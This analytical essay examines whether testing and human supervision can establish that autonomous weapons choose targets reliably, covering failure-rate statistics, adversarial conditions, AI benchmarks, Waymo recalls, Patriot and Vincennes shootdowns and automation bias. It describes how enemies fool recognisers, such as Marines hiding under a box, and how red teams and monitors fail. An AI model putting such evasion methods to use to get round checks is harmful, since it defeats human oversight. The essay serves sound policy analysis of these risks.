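If a weapon fails once in 2,000 uses and its maker wants to show that it fails less than once in 1,000, the true failure rate (p) and the margin below the limit (d) are both 0.0005, and the number of tests needed (n) is about 7,700.

These calculations assume independent trials, which are hard to arrange. An army might run 3,000 trials in 30 sessions of 100, each at one place on one afternoon. If light and terrain determine whether the recogniser works, trials in the same session will tend to have the same result. In the worst case, the army has only 30 independent trials, and the ceiling on the failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. Adding more weapons to each session does not help, because copies running the same software tend to make the same errors.

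Software updates also weaken the result, because the 3,000 trials strictly apply only to the version tested. After engineers retrain a model, they usually have to repeat many of the trials.

### When the enemy chooses the conditions

An error rate is always an average over some mixture of situations. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* proposes dividing test cases into classes and then adjusting the result to the mixture the system is likely to meet:

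overall failure rate = the sum, over all classes, of (how common the class is × the failure rate in that class)

Suppose testers show a recogniser 9,000 vehicles in the open, where it makes 9 mistakes, and 1,000 partly hidden ones, where it makes 20. The overall error rate is 0.29 percent. If half the vehicles in the war zone are partly hidden, the rate rises to 1.05 percent. If the enemy parks every vehicle under trees, it rises to 2 percent, about seven times the rate in testing, even though the recogniser has not changed.

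The paper acknowledges that, at first sight, there seems to be no manageable way to estimate how common each class will be. This is difficult even in peacetime, when nobody is trying to make the estimate wrong. In war, the enemy partly controls how often each class appears and has a reason to make the class the weapon handles worst more common.

Testers could ignore the mixture and make sure the weapon passes in every class. Ten kinds of terrain, five kinds of weather, four times of day and ten types of vehicle make 2,000 classes. At 3,000 clean trials each, the weapon would need six million trials, which testers could run in a computer simulation but not on a test range.

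Even six million trials leave out whatever the testers did not think of. Take the weapon with 3,000 clean trials and a ceiling of 1 in 1,000. After it enters service, the enemy discovers a trick that makes it choose the wrong target 90 percent of the time, and uses the trick in one encounter out of 20. The failure rate could then be

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.9 ≈ 0.046

or about 460 wrongful attacks in 10,000 uses, where the tests had seemed to allow ten at most. The test results were correct for the encounters they sampled, but the army is now in different ones.

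The trick can be simple. In a later book, *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Scharre describes US Marines who spent six days helping engineers train a robot to detect people. The next day, they tried to reach it undetected. Two somersaulted towards it, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a tree. The robot detected none of the eight Marines in the exercise. The engineers had collected plenty of training data, but it showed people walking.

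An enemy can change the conditions only within limits, which depend on the target. An incoming missile's speed is hard to imitate, while a truck is easy to cover, repaint or move into civilian traffic. Test results should therefore stay valid longer for a weapon that relies on physical properties that are hard to fake than for one that relies on appearance.

### Sixteen right answers in a row

Militaries publish little about how their systems perform, so much of the good recent evidence on AI reliability is civilian. Kelly and colleagues gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four. Questions in a family pose the same task but differ in details such as names, word order or layout. Each model answered every question six times.

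The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues used these results to estimate how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or 16 right answers in a row. The estimates averaged 85.8 percent across the five models, and the highest was 92.4 percent, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

Part of this drop occurs because small error rates add up. But GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were concentrated in a few questions that it got wrong nearly every time. If they had been scattered at random, it would have got 16 in a row right only about 70 percent of the time (0.978 to the 16th power), much less often than it did. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six tries, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

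A consistent blind spot in a weapon is easier to catch in testing than a random error, because a tester who happens on it will see the failure at once and can report it. But it is also easier to exploit, since an enemy who discovers it can count on it to work again.

The test also suggests that a tester could easily miss such a spot, because success in one situation was weak evidence of success in a very similar one. Among the 12 best models, most of the families that caused any trouble had just one question that did, and the model answered the other three correctly every time. A tester who picked one question at random from such a family would have found nothing wrong three times out of four.

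Buying systems from several suppliers would reduce the danger of shared flaws, but perhaps by less than hoped. The tested models came from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and they often failed the same questions. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same version, while the other three versions caused hardly any errors.

Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, which is the most worrying result for target recognition. The models misjudged positions and directions, miscounted, and had trouble with partly hidden objects. More computing time for reasoning did little to help. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its consistency score rose by 42 percentage points on mathematical tasks but by only three on visual ones.

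None of these figures is an estimate for a weapon. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the test exaggerates how often models fail at easy tasks. Many of the pictures were AI-generated, and the models tested were chatbots answering questions about pictures, whereas a missile seeker may be trained on one kind of target. People working alone without tools correctly answered 90.8 percent of the original questions, one from each family, which is below the best models' single-try scores. That gives some support to those who think critics hold machines to a standard that human soldiers don't meet.

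### What driverless cars have shown

Driverless cars are a closer comparison, since they are physical machines that use learned models around people who may die if the models are wrong. Waymo, the largest American operator, had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026. By its own count, its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes and 95 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports on an independent study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles.

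Waymo's safety record is strong evidence that a learned system can be safer on average than the people it replaces, but such evidence requires a lot of use. Human drivers on comparable roads have about 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles. By the 3/n rule, a company would have to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash to show that its cars have fewer. Waymo can accumulate that many miles because it gives more than half a million rides a week, but no army uses a weapon that often in peacetime.

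The comparison is limited, however, because the cars in that record kept to city roads that Waymo had mapped beforehand (Quartz, 2026), and Waymo's figures for human drivers leave out freeways. In June 2026, Waymo recalled more than 3,800 cars after at least 13 had driven into freeway construction zones, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). Waymo had paused freeway rides, and after making changes it gradually resumed them from late July.

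Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again, with eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 5 November, three cars entered the same closure near San Francisco (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Another car tried to get round police vehicles holding back traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and the company then stopped freeway rides nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its cars. Waymo says nobody was hurt and no car hit anything.

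A fleet can evidently have a low average rate of harm and still keep making a specific error. Waymo's engineers knew about the problem with construction zones by May, had every reason to fix it, and thought they had dealt with it well enough to resume. Road crews also put out cones and signs to help drivers notice a closure, whereas an enemy would try to deceive an autonomous weapon.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's record is hard to interpret because its software and vehicles keep changing, so many of the miles were driven by versions no longer on the road. Remote staff also help the cars when they get stuck, so the record reflects human help that a weapon would not have after losing its radio link.

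Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us*, a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), applies the experience of these cars to weapons. Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, sorts crashes of self-driving cars in California in 2023 by their apparent cause:

| Apparent cause | Share of crashes | Anticipated in design? |
|---|---|---|
| The car braked for an obstacle that was probably not there, and another driver hit it from behind | 50% | No |
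| The car handled someone else's unexpected action badly | 33% | No |
| The car failed to detect something | 10% | Yes |
| The car saw correctly but made a bad plan | 7% | Yes |

On this count, five crashes in six were of kinds that the designers had not anticipated and that appeared only on real roads. This is a share of crashes, so it does not measure how dangerous the cars were. About 30 percent of crashes between human drivers are also rear-end collisions, so some of the first group would probably have happened without a phantom obstacle.

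One accident from that year shows how several failures can combine. A driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car predicted the collision at least seven seconds ahead but sped up, then braked too late, and she ended up underneath. The car had no sensor that could detect her there, and it pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. A programmer might have tested for a pedestrian in the road, and even for one hit by another car, without considering what the car should do when the person disappeared from view.

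Cummings concludes that simulation alone will never reveal such latent failures, and calls for physical test ranges and shared protocols for testing military AI. The claim about simulation is convincing, because a simulator contains only what its builders thought of. But test ranges have a similar limit, since people design them too. The self-driving cars failed in unexpected ways while driving among the general public in San Francisco, and for most weapons the nearest equivalent setting would be a war.

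The paper is less reliable on generative AI, which produces text and images, though its concern about consistency has held up better than its concern about ability. It calls the technology unfit for weapons partly because models cannot do mathematics dependably and score at most 53 percent on spatial reasoning, but those findings come from models of about 2020 to 2024. AI has since proved the Riemann hypothesis, long one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and GPT-6.2 Astra got 16 answers in a row right in 90 percent of the spatial families in *Humanity's First Exam*. The two percentages come from different tests and are not directly comparable, but a rule based on the older figure would already be out of date.

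Cummings wants people to certify military AI after much more rigorous testing than it gets today. She does not want a ban, because the same AI is also used in homes and airliners. Someone could accept all her evidence about hidden failures and still think better testing is the remedy.

### What the defenders of testing propose

People who trust testing usually want to combine tests before fielding with several measures that continue afterwards, rather than allow unlimited use after one large test. These measures limit different things.

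With *staged fielding*, an army first uses a few weapons in easy conditions and adds more as their record grows. Starting with a few limits the damage from a flaw they all share. The growing record also lowers the statistical upper limit on their error rate, which falls to about 1 in 100 after 300 strikes without a mistake. Staged fielding catches common failures while few weapons are in use, but it is less likely to catch rare ones. An enemy who discovers early how to trick the weapon may also wait to do so until the army depends on it. Waymo had driven on freeways for years before it offered passengers freeway trips in November 2025, but it still met the construction-zone problem on a large scale afterwards.

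A *red team* plays the enemy and searches for failures. It can find in a week what random trials would miss for years, because it goes straight to the situations that look difficult. But its results are not a fair sample. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) notes that people who test AI often choose as few as 10 to 50 cases, and decide as they go what to try next and when to stop. Nobody can calculate an average failure rate from tests like these.

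The same paper proposes "testing by betting" as a way to draw valid conclusions from such a search. Suppose a manufacturer claims that its weapon misidentifies no type of vehicle more than 1 percent of the time. An auditor starts with one token and repeatedly bets that the weapon will misidentify the next vehicle, at odds that would be fair if the failure rate were exactly 1 percent. If the manufacturer is right, the chance that the auditor will ever turn one token into 20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter which vehicles the auditor picks or when the auditor stops. Reaching 20 tokens is therefore good evidence that the claim is false.

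This makes a red team's successes much more useful to a weapons reviewer, but its failures remain hard to interpret. If the team finds no weakness, the weapon may be sound, or the team may have lacked the time or imagination to find one. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences that had all survived earlier attacks.

*Monitoring in use* means recording what the weapons do and withdrawing them when something goes wrong. It can limit how long a flaw lasts if someone notices it. This is fairly easy with cars, because the vehicle survives, its cameras record the incident and witnesses complain. A loitering munition destroys itself and the evidence, in territory the enemy may control, and the army may record a burnt-out civilian truck as a successful strike. Monitoring would then make the weapon look more reliable than it is. Withdrawal is also harder for an army. Waymo could stop its freeway service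 without much harm to anyone, but an army in the middle of a battle may have no replacement for a weapon it withdraws.

Software can do some of the monitoring by holding fire when the sensor readings look unlike anything in the training data. This should catch many accidental shifts in conditions, such as an unfamiliar landscape. It offers less protection against a deception that an enemy has designed to look familiar.

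Narrow operating conditions limit where and when a weapon can be used and what kinds of target it can attack. They also make tests more informative, since a weapon used only over open water needs no trials in city traffic. In Trumbull's post for the Lieber Institute, a commander relies on such limits to keep a drone away from school buses. Trumbull adds that the limits work only if designers build the necessary controls into the weapon and the army trains its operators to use them.

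The width of the limits matters a great deal. Trumbull also describes a weapon that searches 100 square miles for tanks for 24 hours. It might find one in an empty field or on a busy street, and the commander could not learn which from tests of its recogniser. An enemy can also change what is inside the area by moving vehicles or people into it. The limits also depend on equipment that may fail. A weapon that receives false position signals can leave its permitted area even if its recogniser works correctly.

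For a weapon that attacks only fast incoming missiles over open sea, these measures and ordinary trials can probably give a reviewer enough evidence to apply existing law, because the tests resemble real use and the enemy has few ways to make a passing ship look like a missile. For a learned recogniser that picks out vehicles or people in a town, no feasible number of trials can establish an upper limit on the failure rate that will continue to hold, so the precautionary side has the stronger argument. A reviewer could still approve such a weapon with strict limits on numbers, place and time, but would be relying on those limits far more than on the tests. The reviewer could usefully ask the maker how many people could die if the true error rate were 50 times the measured one.

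## Whether human supervisors catch machine errors

When tests cannot show how often a weapon will choose the wrong target, an army can still have a person check each attack. This helps only if the person rejects bad targets that the machine would have attacked. Suppose software proposes 200 targets and 10 of them are wrong. A reviewer who catches 60 percent of the errors lets 4 through, and one who catches 20 percent lets 8 through. In general, the number of wrongful attacks is

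N × e × (1 − c)

where N is the number of proposed targets, e is the share that are wrong, and c is the reviewer's catch rate.

A reviewer can catch some kinds of error more often than others. Suppose 6 of the 10 wrong targets are ordinary mistakes, such as outdated addresses, and the other 4 are civilian trucks that an enemy has made to look like missile launchers, both to the software and on the reviewer's screen. A reviewer who catches 60 percent of the ordinary mistakes and none of the disguised trucks misses 6.4 of the 10 errors on average, and would miss all 10 if every one were a disguised truck.

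A second reviewer may add less than one would expect. If two people judge independently and each catches 60 percent of ordinary errors, together they miss only 16 percent (0.4 × 0.4). But if both rely on the same false information, or the second assumes that the first has checked it, the second may catch nothing that the first missed.

Armies do not publish catch rates from combat. The evidence comes from accident inquiries, experiments and disputed accounts of recent wars.

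### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work with the Patriot air-defence system as an Army psychologist. The system has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises it, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. Its designers took the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among ordinary aircraft, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which the Patriot seemed to do well against Iraqi missiles. Hawley warned about the dangers in a 1992 paper, to no effect.

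In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews had to stop ballistic missiles, and they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, called the missile defence a substantial success. The crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none did any damage. But Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

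The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), as the Tornado began its descent, a symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The software classified objects partly by their flight path, and its criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, including many that Iraq did not have.

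The battery's crew sent an electronic signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The Tornado's transponder had a fault that its aircrew did not know about. All coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air traffic and could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

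The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the decision time at under ten seconds. The two figures may measure different parts of the engagement, but even a minute was short for checking with headquarters through a relay. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But they had trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had spent little time on false alarms. US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the existing rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

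Commanders then wanted a second look before any launch, so they had batteries keep their launchers on standby, which let the system stay in automatic mode without firing. This safeguard failed on 2 April. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's findings that one battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also marked it as a missile. Seconds later a second battery reported a missile too. Each unit's report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered a launch.

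Hawley gives a different account of how the incident ended. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only that the crews should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired by itself. The supposed missile was a false track created by radar interference, and when the interceptor arrived and searched for its target, it found the F/A-18.

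*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains that Patriot radars operating close together could produce such "ghost tracks" when they followed the same aircraft. If that happened here, the second battery's report provided little independent confirmation.

The crews also had more reason to doubt the alarms than their training suggested. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the campaign, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile engaged. With that many friendly flights, even a system that rarely mistook one for a threat could produce a large share of false alarms. Two of the 11 engagements by American crews hit friendly aircraft.

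### What changed afterwards

After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. The crews launched no more missiles in that campaign, but Iraq also fired no more ballistic missiles at them, so it is hard to judge how well the new check worked. Hawley thought the rule had in effect taken the Patriot out of the fight, since crews often have too little time to ask permission.

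The British inquiry led to changes to the Tornado, including a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. The US Army increased oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But in a 2006 test of new software, crews still made similar errors far too often. In 2017 Hawley reported that such errors continued when tests departed from the script, that training was still too short, and that soldiers often left the job before they had mastered it.

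The crews did what the Army had trained them to do, and Hawley does not put most of the blame on them. *Machine Failing* traces the problem to the 1980s, when the Army and its contractor put off soldiers' feedback until it was too late to change the basic design. The Army knew from tests that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft and assumed that operators would make up for this, but nobody tested whether they could.

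The Patriot would probably have shot down the Tornado without human supervision too, so the crew did not cause that error. They could have vetoed the shot but had no good grounds for doing so.

### An airliner that was climbing

People can also make mistakes when the machine's data are right. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and that the crew overruled it. They cite this as a case of *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement.

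The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) contradicts this. Aegis collected accurate data, including the aircraft's altitude, but it could not identify types of aircraft, so people had to do that.

The airliner had taken off 27 minutes late from an airport that Iran's air force also used, while the *Vincennes* was in a gun battle with Iranian speedboats. *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history (Cox, 2018), describes how the errors accumulated. An operator picked up a military transponder code, most likely from an F-14 fighter on the ground, and attributed it to the airliner. A sailor looked for the flight in the timetable and missed it, partly because of a time-zone difference and dim light. The aircraft did not answer repeated radio warnings.

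The captain had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire. In the last half-minute or so before he decided to fire, he heard that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, when it was actually climbing.

Cox attributes this mistake partly to the computer, which had merged the airliner's track with one from another ship and given the merged track a new number. The old number, 4474, now belonged to a US Navy jet far away. When the captain asked about 4474, he was told, correctly, that it was descending.

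The screens made the mistake harder to notice. They displayed altitude but had no indicator of whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare successive readings during a battle. According to *Machine Failing*, the engineer Matt Jaffe had pushed unsuccessfully for such an indicator in the 1970s. After the disaster, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended adding one to the ship's large display. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that the Pentagon also planned psychological testing for Aegis operators.

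The chairman doubted that the wrong altitude was decisive, because the captain had other reasons to feel threatened. If he was right, accurate information about the climb might not have saved the airliner. But the chairman was a senior officer defending a subordinate's decision, and other captains on the scene were more critical.

One of those captains, David Carlson of the nearby frigate USS *Sides*, correctly concluded that the aircraft was an airliner. He had received the same report of an F-14, but his radar showed the aircraft climbing steadily, and it gave off none of the radar signals he would expect from a fighter. He did not tell the *Vincennes* because he assumed its superior radar gave its crew a better picture than his own.

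The *Sides* was not fighting speedboats, which probably helped, though the two captains also differed in temperament. The *Vincennes* is an obvious example for anyone who shares Heller's low opinion of human judgement under stress, but a machine programmed to fire at any approaching unidentified aircraft that ignored warnings would also have shot down the airliner.

The case also suggests that the errors a supervisor can add depend on the powers the system's design gives them. The captain of the *Vincennes* could start an attack himself, so he could add errors of his own. A reviewer who can only reject a weapon's proposals cannot create a new wrongful attack, but may block a lawful one.

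### Experiments with advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubts. It can lead people to follow bad advice, or to miss a danger because the machine gave no warning.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, participants saw ten pictures of partly obscured aircraft and had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received advice, described as coming from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was randomly assigned to be right or wrong.

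In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, people with a moderate AI background were the most likely to switch, with an estimated chance of 25 percent, compared with 20 percent for those with the least background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among people who know just enough to think they understand the technology.

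Switching is an imperfect measure of bias, since changing a wrong answer is sensible. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than chance. People that unsure of their own judgement have good reason to listen to advice, whatever its source.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study:

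| | Cadets | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after advice | 14% | 23% |
| More likely to switch if told the adviser was well tested | Yes, nearly twice as likely | No clear difference |

Whether the advice came from an AI or a human made no significant difference to the cadets. They seem to have considered the adviser's testing, as they should. The comparison group followed wrong AI advice in 9 percent of the easier trials, where they could have checked the answer against the picture. That percentage appears to include trials where the advice was right, so the group would have followed more than 9 percent of the wrong advice.

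Kahn and colleagues conclude that military education may reduce automation bias, but other differences between the groups could also explain their result. The cadets were much better at recognising the aircraft, so they needed less help. They also took the test three years after the comparison group, when AI was more familiar. The test itself was a 12-minute survey taken for a little course credit, in conditions very different from operating a Patriot battery at night.

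Other research gives some reason for optimism. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and earned more by working fast. Studies of experts doing something close to their real job found much weaker bias or none. A targeting officer is an expert with a great deal at stake, but an officer who must approve dozens of targets in an hour also has an incentive to work fast.

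Kahn and colleagues report, from a review of earlier research, that people make more of these errors when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Better software can therefore make people worse at supervising it. Wrongful attacks may still become less frequent. Suppose an improved system gets 2 targets in 200 wrong instead of 10, and its reviewer's catch rate falls from 60 to 20 percent. On average 1.6 errors get through, compared with 4 before. But if an enemy finds a way to fool the improved system, it will make many more errors, and its reviewer will have stopped expecting any.

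### Twenty seconds per target

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published interviews with six intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that had reportedly marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers described spending about 20 seconds on a name before approving an air strike, mostly to check that the target was a man. They reportedly knew that about one name in ten was wrong.

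The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting, also think the claim that operators had only seconds was probably incorrect. They think the army's use of Lavender reflected how much certainty its commanders required.

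That explanation changes the problem but does not remove it. If commanders accept less certain identifications, a larger share of targets will be wrong, and reviewers will have more errors to catch.

The length of the final approval does not by itself determine whether a supervisor will catch an error. Twenty seconds may be enough if analysts have already spent a day on the target, but far too little if nobody has. Checking 200 targets for 20 seconds each takes a little over an hour, while ten minutes each would take more than 33 hours. An army that wants ten-minute reviews needs more reviewers or fewer targets.

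The United States has used AI to speed up targeting in its war with Iran. Its Maven Smart System combines data from many sources and helps identify targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, US Central Command reportedly used it to get information to commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and struck thousands of targets in a short time. Before the war, an American unit using Maven needed 20 people to match the performance of a 2003 targeting cell of more than 2,000.

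Faster delivery of information could give commanders more time to think. It could also lead them to approve more targets in the same time, with far fewer people to notice that something looks odd. Outsiders cannot work out the catch rate in either war without knowing how many proposals reviewers rejected and how many of those were wrong.

Lavender and Maven are not autonomous weapons, but a rule requiring a human in the loop would produce this kind of approval, and a very hurried person could satisfy the rule.

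### When supervision has worked

The evidence that supervisors catch machine errors comes mostly from single cases. Petrov thought five missiles were too few for a real attack, the American officer over Serbia saw a church steeple, and Carlson noticed that the supposed fighter was climbing. Each had some reason to doubt the machine's label, which the people who attacked the Tornado lacked. We know about these cases because someone caught the error, so they cannot show how often people do.

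Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found the most effective design measures against misplaced trust make people check the machine's output for themselves. Merely explaining the output can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

Training helps if it includes cases where the machine is wrong. Hawley wants crews to practise on "tough cases" and learn from experience when to trust the system. Army investigators had criticised Patriot training for "rote drills", which taught crews to carry out procedures smoothly without asking whether the target made sense.

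Workload can be too low as well as too high. The general who asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate the Patriot shootdowns described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." People are bad at watching a screen where almost nothing happens, and after a long quiet spell they need time to work out what is going on. Reducing supervisors' workload may therefore make them slower to respond.

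Supervisors also have to feel free to refuse. Kahn and colleagues note that psychologists have found people blame a harmful act more than an equally harmful failure to act. This discourages a supervisor on the loop from stopping a weapon. Requiring approval reverses the effect, because the supervisor must then act to allow an attack rather than to stop one. This is a reason to keep the human in the loop where time allows.

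### Control in name only

Hawley writes that for about 20 years the Pentagon required "positive human control" of systems like the Patriot without clearly defining it. In practice, officials considered the requirement met even if there was little more than a "warm body" at the controls. Hawley considers an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew to be effectively uncrewed.

Some critics go further and hold that nominal control is worse than none, because it reassures people. The opening example shows how this could happen. Suppose the army would trust its software with only 50 targets if it had no reviewer. At the same error rate, 2.5 of them would be wrong. If adding a reviewer makes the army confident enough to attack all 200, 8 wrongful attacks get through when the reviewer catches 20 percent of errors, and 4 when the reviewer catches 60 percent. Both totals are higher than 2.5 because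 the army carries out four times as many attacks, although review makes each one somewhat safer.

The Patriot's history gives this argument some support, since the Army tolerated known software faults on the untested assumption that crews would handle them. A nominal supervisor can also take the blame for a decision the machine made. An Army board wanted to reprimand the officer in the F/A-18 case for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair, and Central Command eventually punished nobody.

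The same failures can also be read as evidence that nominal human control is better than none. Removing the crew would not have fixed the broad criteria, the missing codes or the broken transponder in the Tornado incident. If the list of targets is fixed, even a reviewer who catches only 20 percent of the errors prevents two in ten wrongful attacks. Nominal control is therefore worse than none only if armies become more cautious without it, and a government that wants to use a weapon might not become more cautious. When the Air Force lost confidence in the Patriot crews, it imposed a stricter human check.

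Hawley thinks it is in many ways unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably, but he also thinks the machines are not reliable enough to operate unsupervised. He calls this the "dangerous middle ground" of automation. He accepts highly automatic operation against a mass missile attack, where operators could not keep up. In other cases, he wants much better training and less trust in the system.

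It is reasonable to keep human control and to demand evidence that it works. Airport security services test their screeners by inserting false images of weapons into X-ray pictures, and an army could test its reviewers in a similar way. If it planted 50 known errors among real target proposals, with a safeguard to stop any attack on them, and its reviewers caught 10, their catch rate for such errors would be about 20 percent. The army could then give them more time or better information, or send them fewer targets, and measure again. As with tests of the weapon itself, the result would apply only to the kinds of error that the testers had thought to include.

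## What a human control requirement costs

If reviewers get more time or fewer targets, some attacks will happen late or not at all. A few of those attacks would have stopped a missile or saved soldiers under fire. A requirement for human control can therefore lead to deaths, and the case for it is incomplete until someone has tried to estimate how many.

### Risks on both sides

The best-known objection to precautionary rules comes from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he argues that the strong version of the principle "leads in no direction at all", because restrictions also create risks and so the principle counts against them too. A government that followed it could reject an automatic missile defence because the software might fail, and also reject a human crew because they might be too slow.

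Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems useful only because people look at some risks and ignore others. They dislike losses more than they like equal gains, worry more about unfamiliar dangers than familiar ones, and forget how unlikely a vivid disaster is. These biases could distort thinking about autonomous weapons. People may worry more about a swarm going out of control, which is easy to picture, than about a tired crew bombing the wrong house, which is a familiar danger. In *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making* (2005), Sunstein lists "even war" among the subjects to which governments might apply the principle, but recommends weighing costs against benefits instead.

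This objection mostly doesn't apply to milder versions of the principle. The Rio Declaration covers only cost-effective measures, so anyone who applies it has to consider costs. Sunstein also accepts that it makes sense to spend money guarding against a small chance of disaster, as people do when they buy insurance. But a rule that keeps autonomous weapons out of service until their makers prove them safe is a strong version, so its defenders need a better answer to the objection.

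The philosopher Jeroen Hopster, writing about climate policy, defends precaution as a rule for cases where cost–benefit analysis gives no answer. AI weapons could be such a case. Hopster adds that the threat must be a realistic possibility, which stops people from using precaution to justify any fear. Failures shared by many copies of a system meet this condition, since one such failure disabled the computers of eight F-22s at once.

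The philosopher Stephen Gardiner limits precaution to cases that suit the *maximin* rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule makes sense when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about what they might gain by taking a risk, and could not accept the worst outcome of taking it. These conditions may hold for a country at peace that is considering a new loitering munition, but they do not hold for Ukraine, because the worst outcome of holding back a weapon might be losing the war.

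Limiting precaution to catastrophes weakens Sunstein's objection but doesn't remove it, so someone still has to compare the harms. That comparison should count against a human control requirement only what an army loses by keeping a person in charge. If AI helps just as much when a person approves each attack, the army loses none of that help under the requirement.

### Whether autonomy would spare civilians

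On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians. People controlled the attack throughout. According to RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022), the military mistook an aid worker for an Islamic State fighter and did not see children outside the frame of the drone's video. A more accurate missile would not have prevented either mistake.

Lawfare reports that experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents found that misidentification caused half of those that harmed civilians in Afghanistan. Better aim could therefore have prevented at most the other half, and probably fewer, since some of those presumably involved civilians whom nobody had noticed. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022), a study for the American research organisation CNA, similarly concludes that a precision-guided munition does not protect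 civilians whom its users have mistaken for a military target.

To spare civilians, an autonomous weapon would have to identify targets better than people do. *AI and Autonomy in War* (Lewis, 2018), an earlier CNA study, considers two philosophers' proposed standard that such a weapon should pose less risk to civilians than a human soldier does. Lewis thinks militaries could check this with operational data, and suggests that if a machine proved safer in some setting, the duty to take feasible precautions might oblige them to use it. But there was little to compare in 2018, when no weapon had yet needed the senior-level review that Pentagon policy requires for some autonomous systems.

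Lewis reports that assessments of operations in Afghanistan found drones more likely to cause civilian casualties than crewed aircraft, a difference militaries had not previously recognised. People were flying those drones, so the finding is not evidence against autonomy, but it does show why armies should measure whether a new weapon spares civilians instead of assuming that it will.

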